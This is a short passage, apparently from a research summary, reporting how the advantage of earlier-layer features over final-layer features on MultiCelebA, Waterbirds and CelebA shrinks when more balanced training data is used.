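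Comparing results with small and large amounts of data also helps show whether the last layer has lost information, because extra examples cannot restore it. When Uselis and Oh used at most 3% of the balanced data on MultiCelebA, the best earlier layer beat the final features by 27 points. When they used all of it, the lead was only three to six points, depending on how they chose the settings. The lead also shrank from 5.7 points to 0.1 on Waterbirds and from 3.4 to 1.1 on CelebA. Most of the initial gaps therefore came from information that was still in the final features but hard to extract from a few examples.
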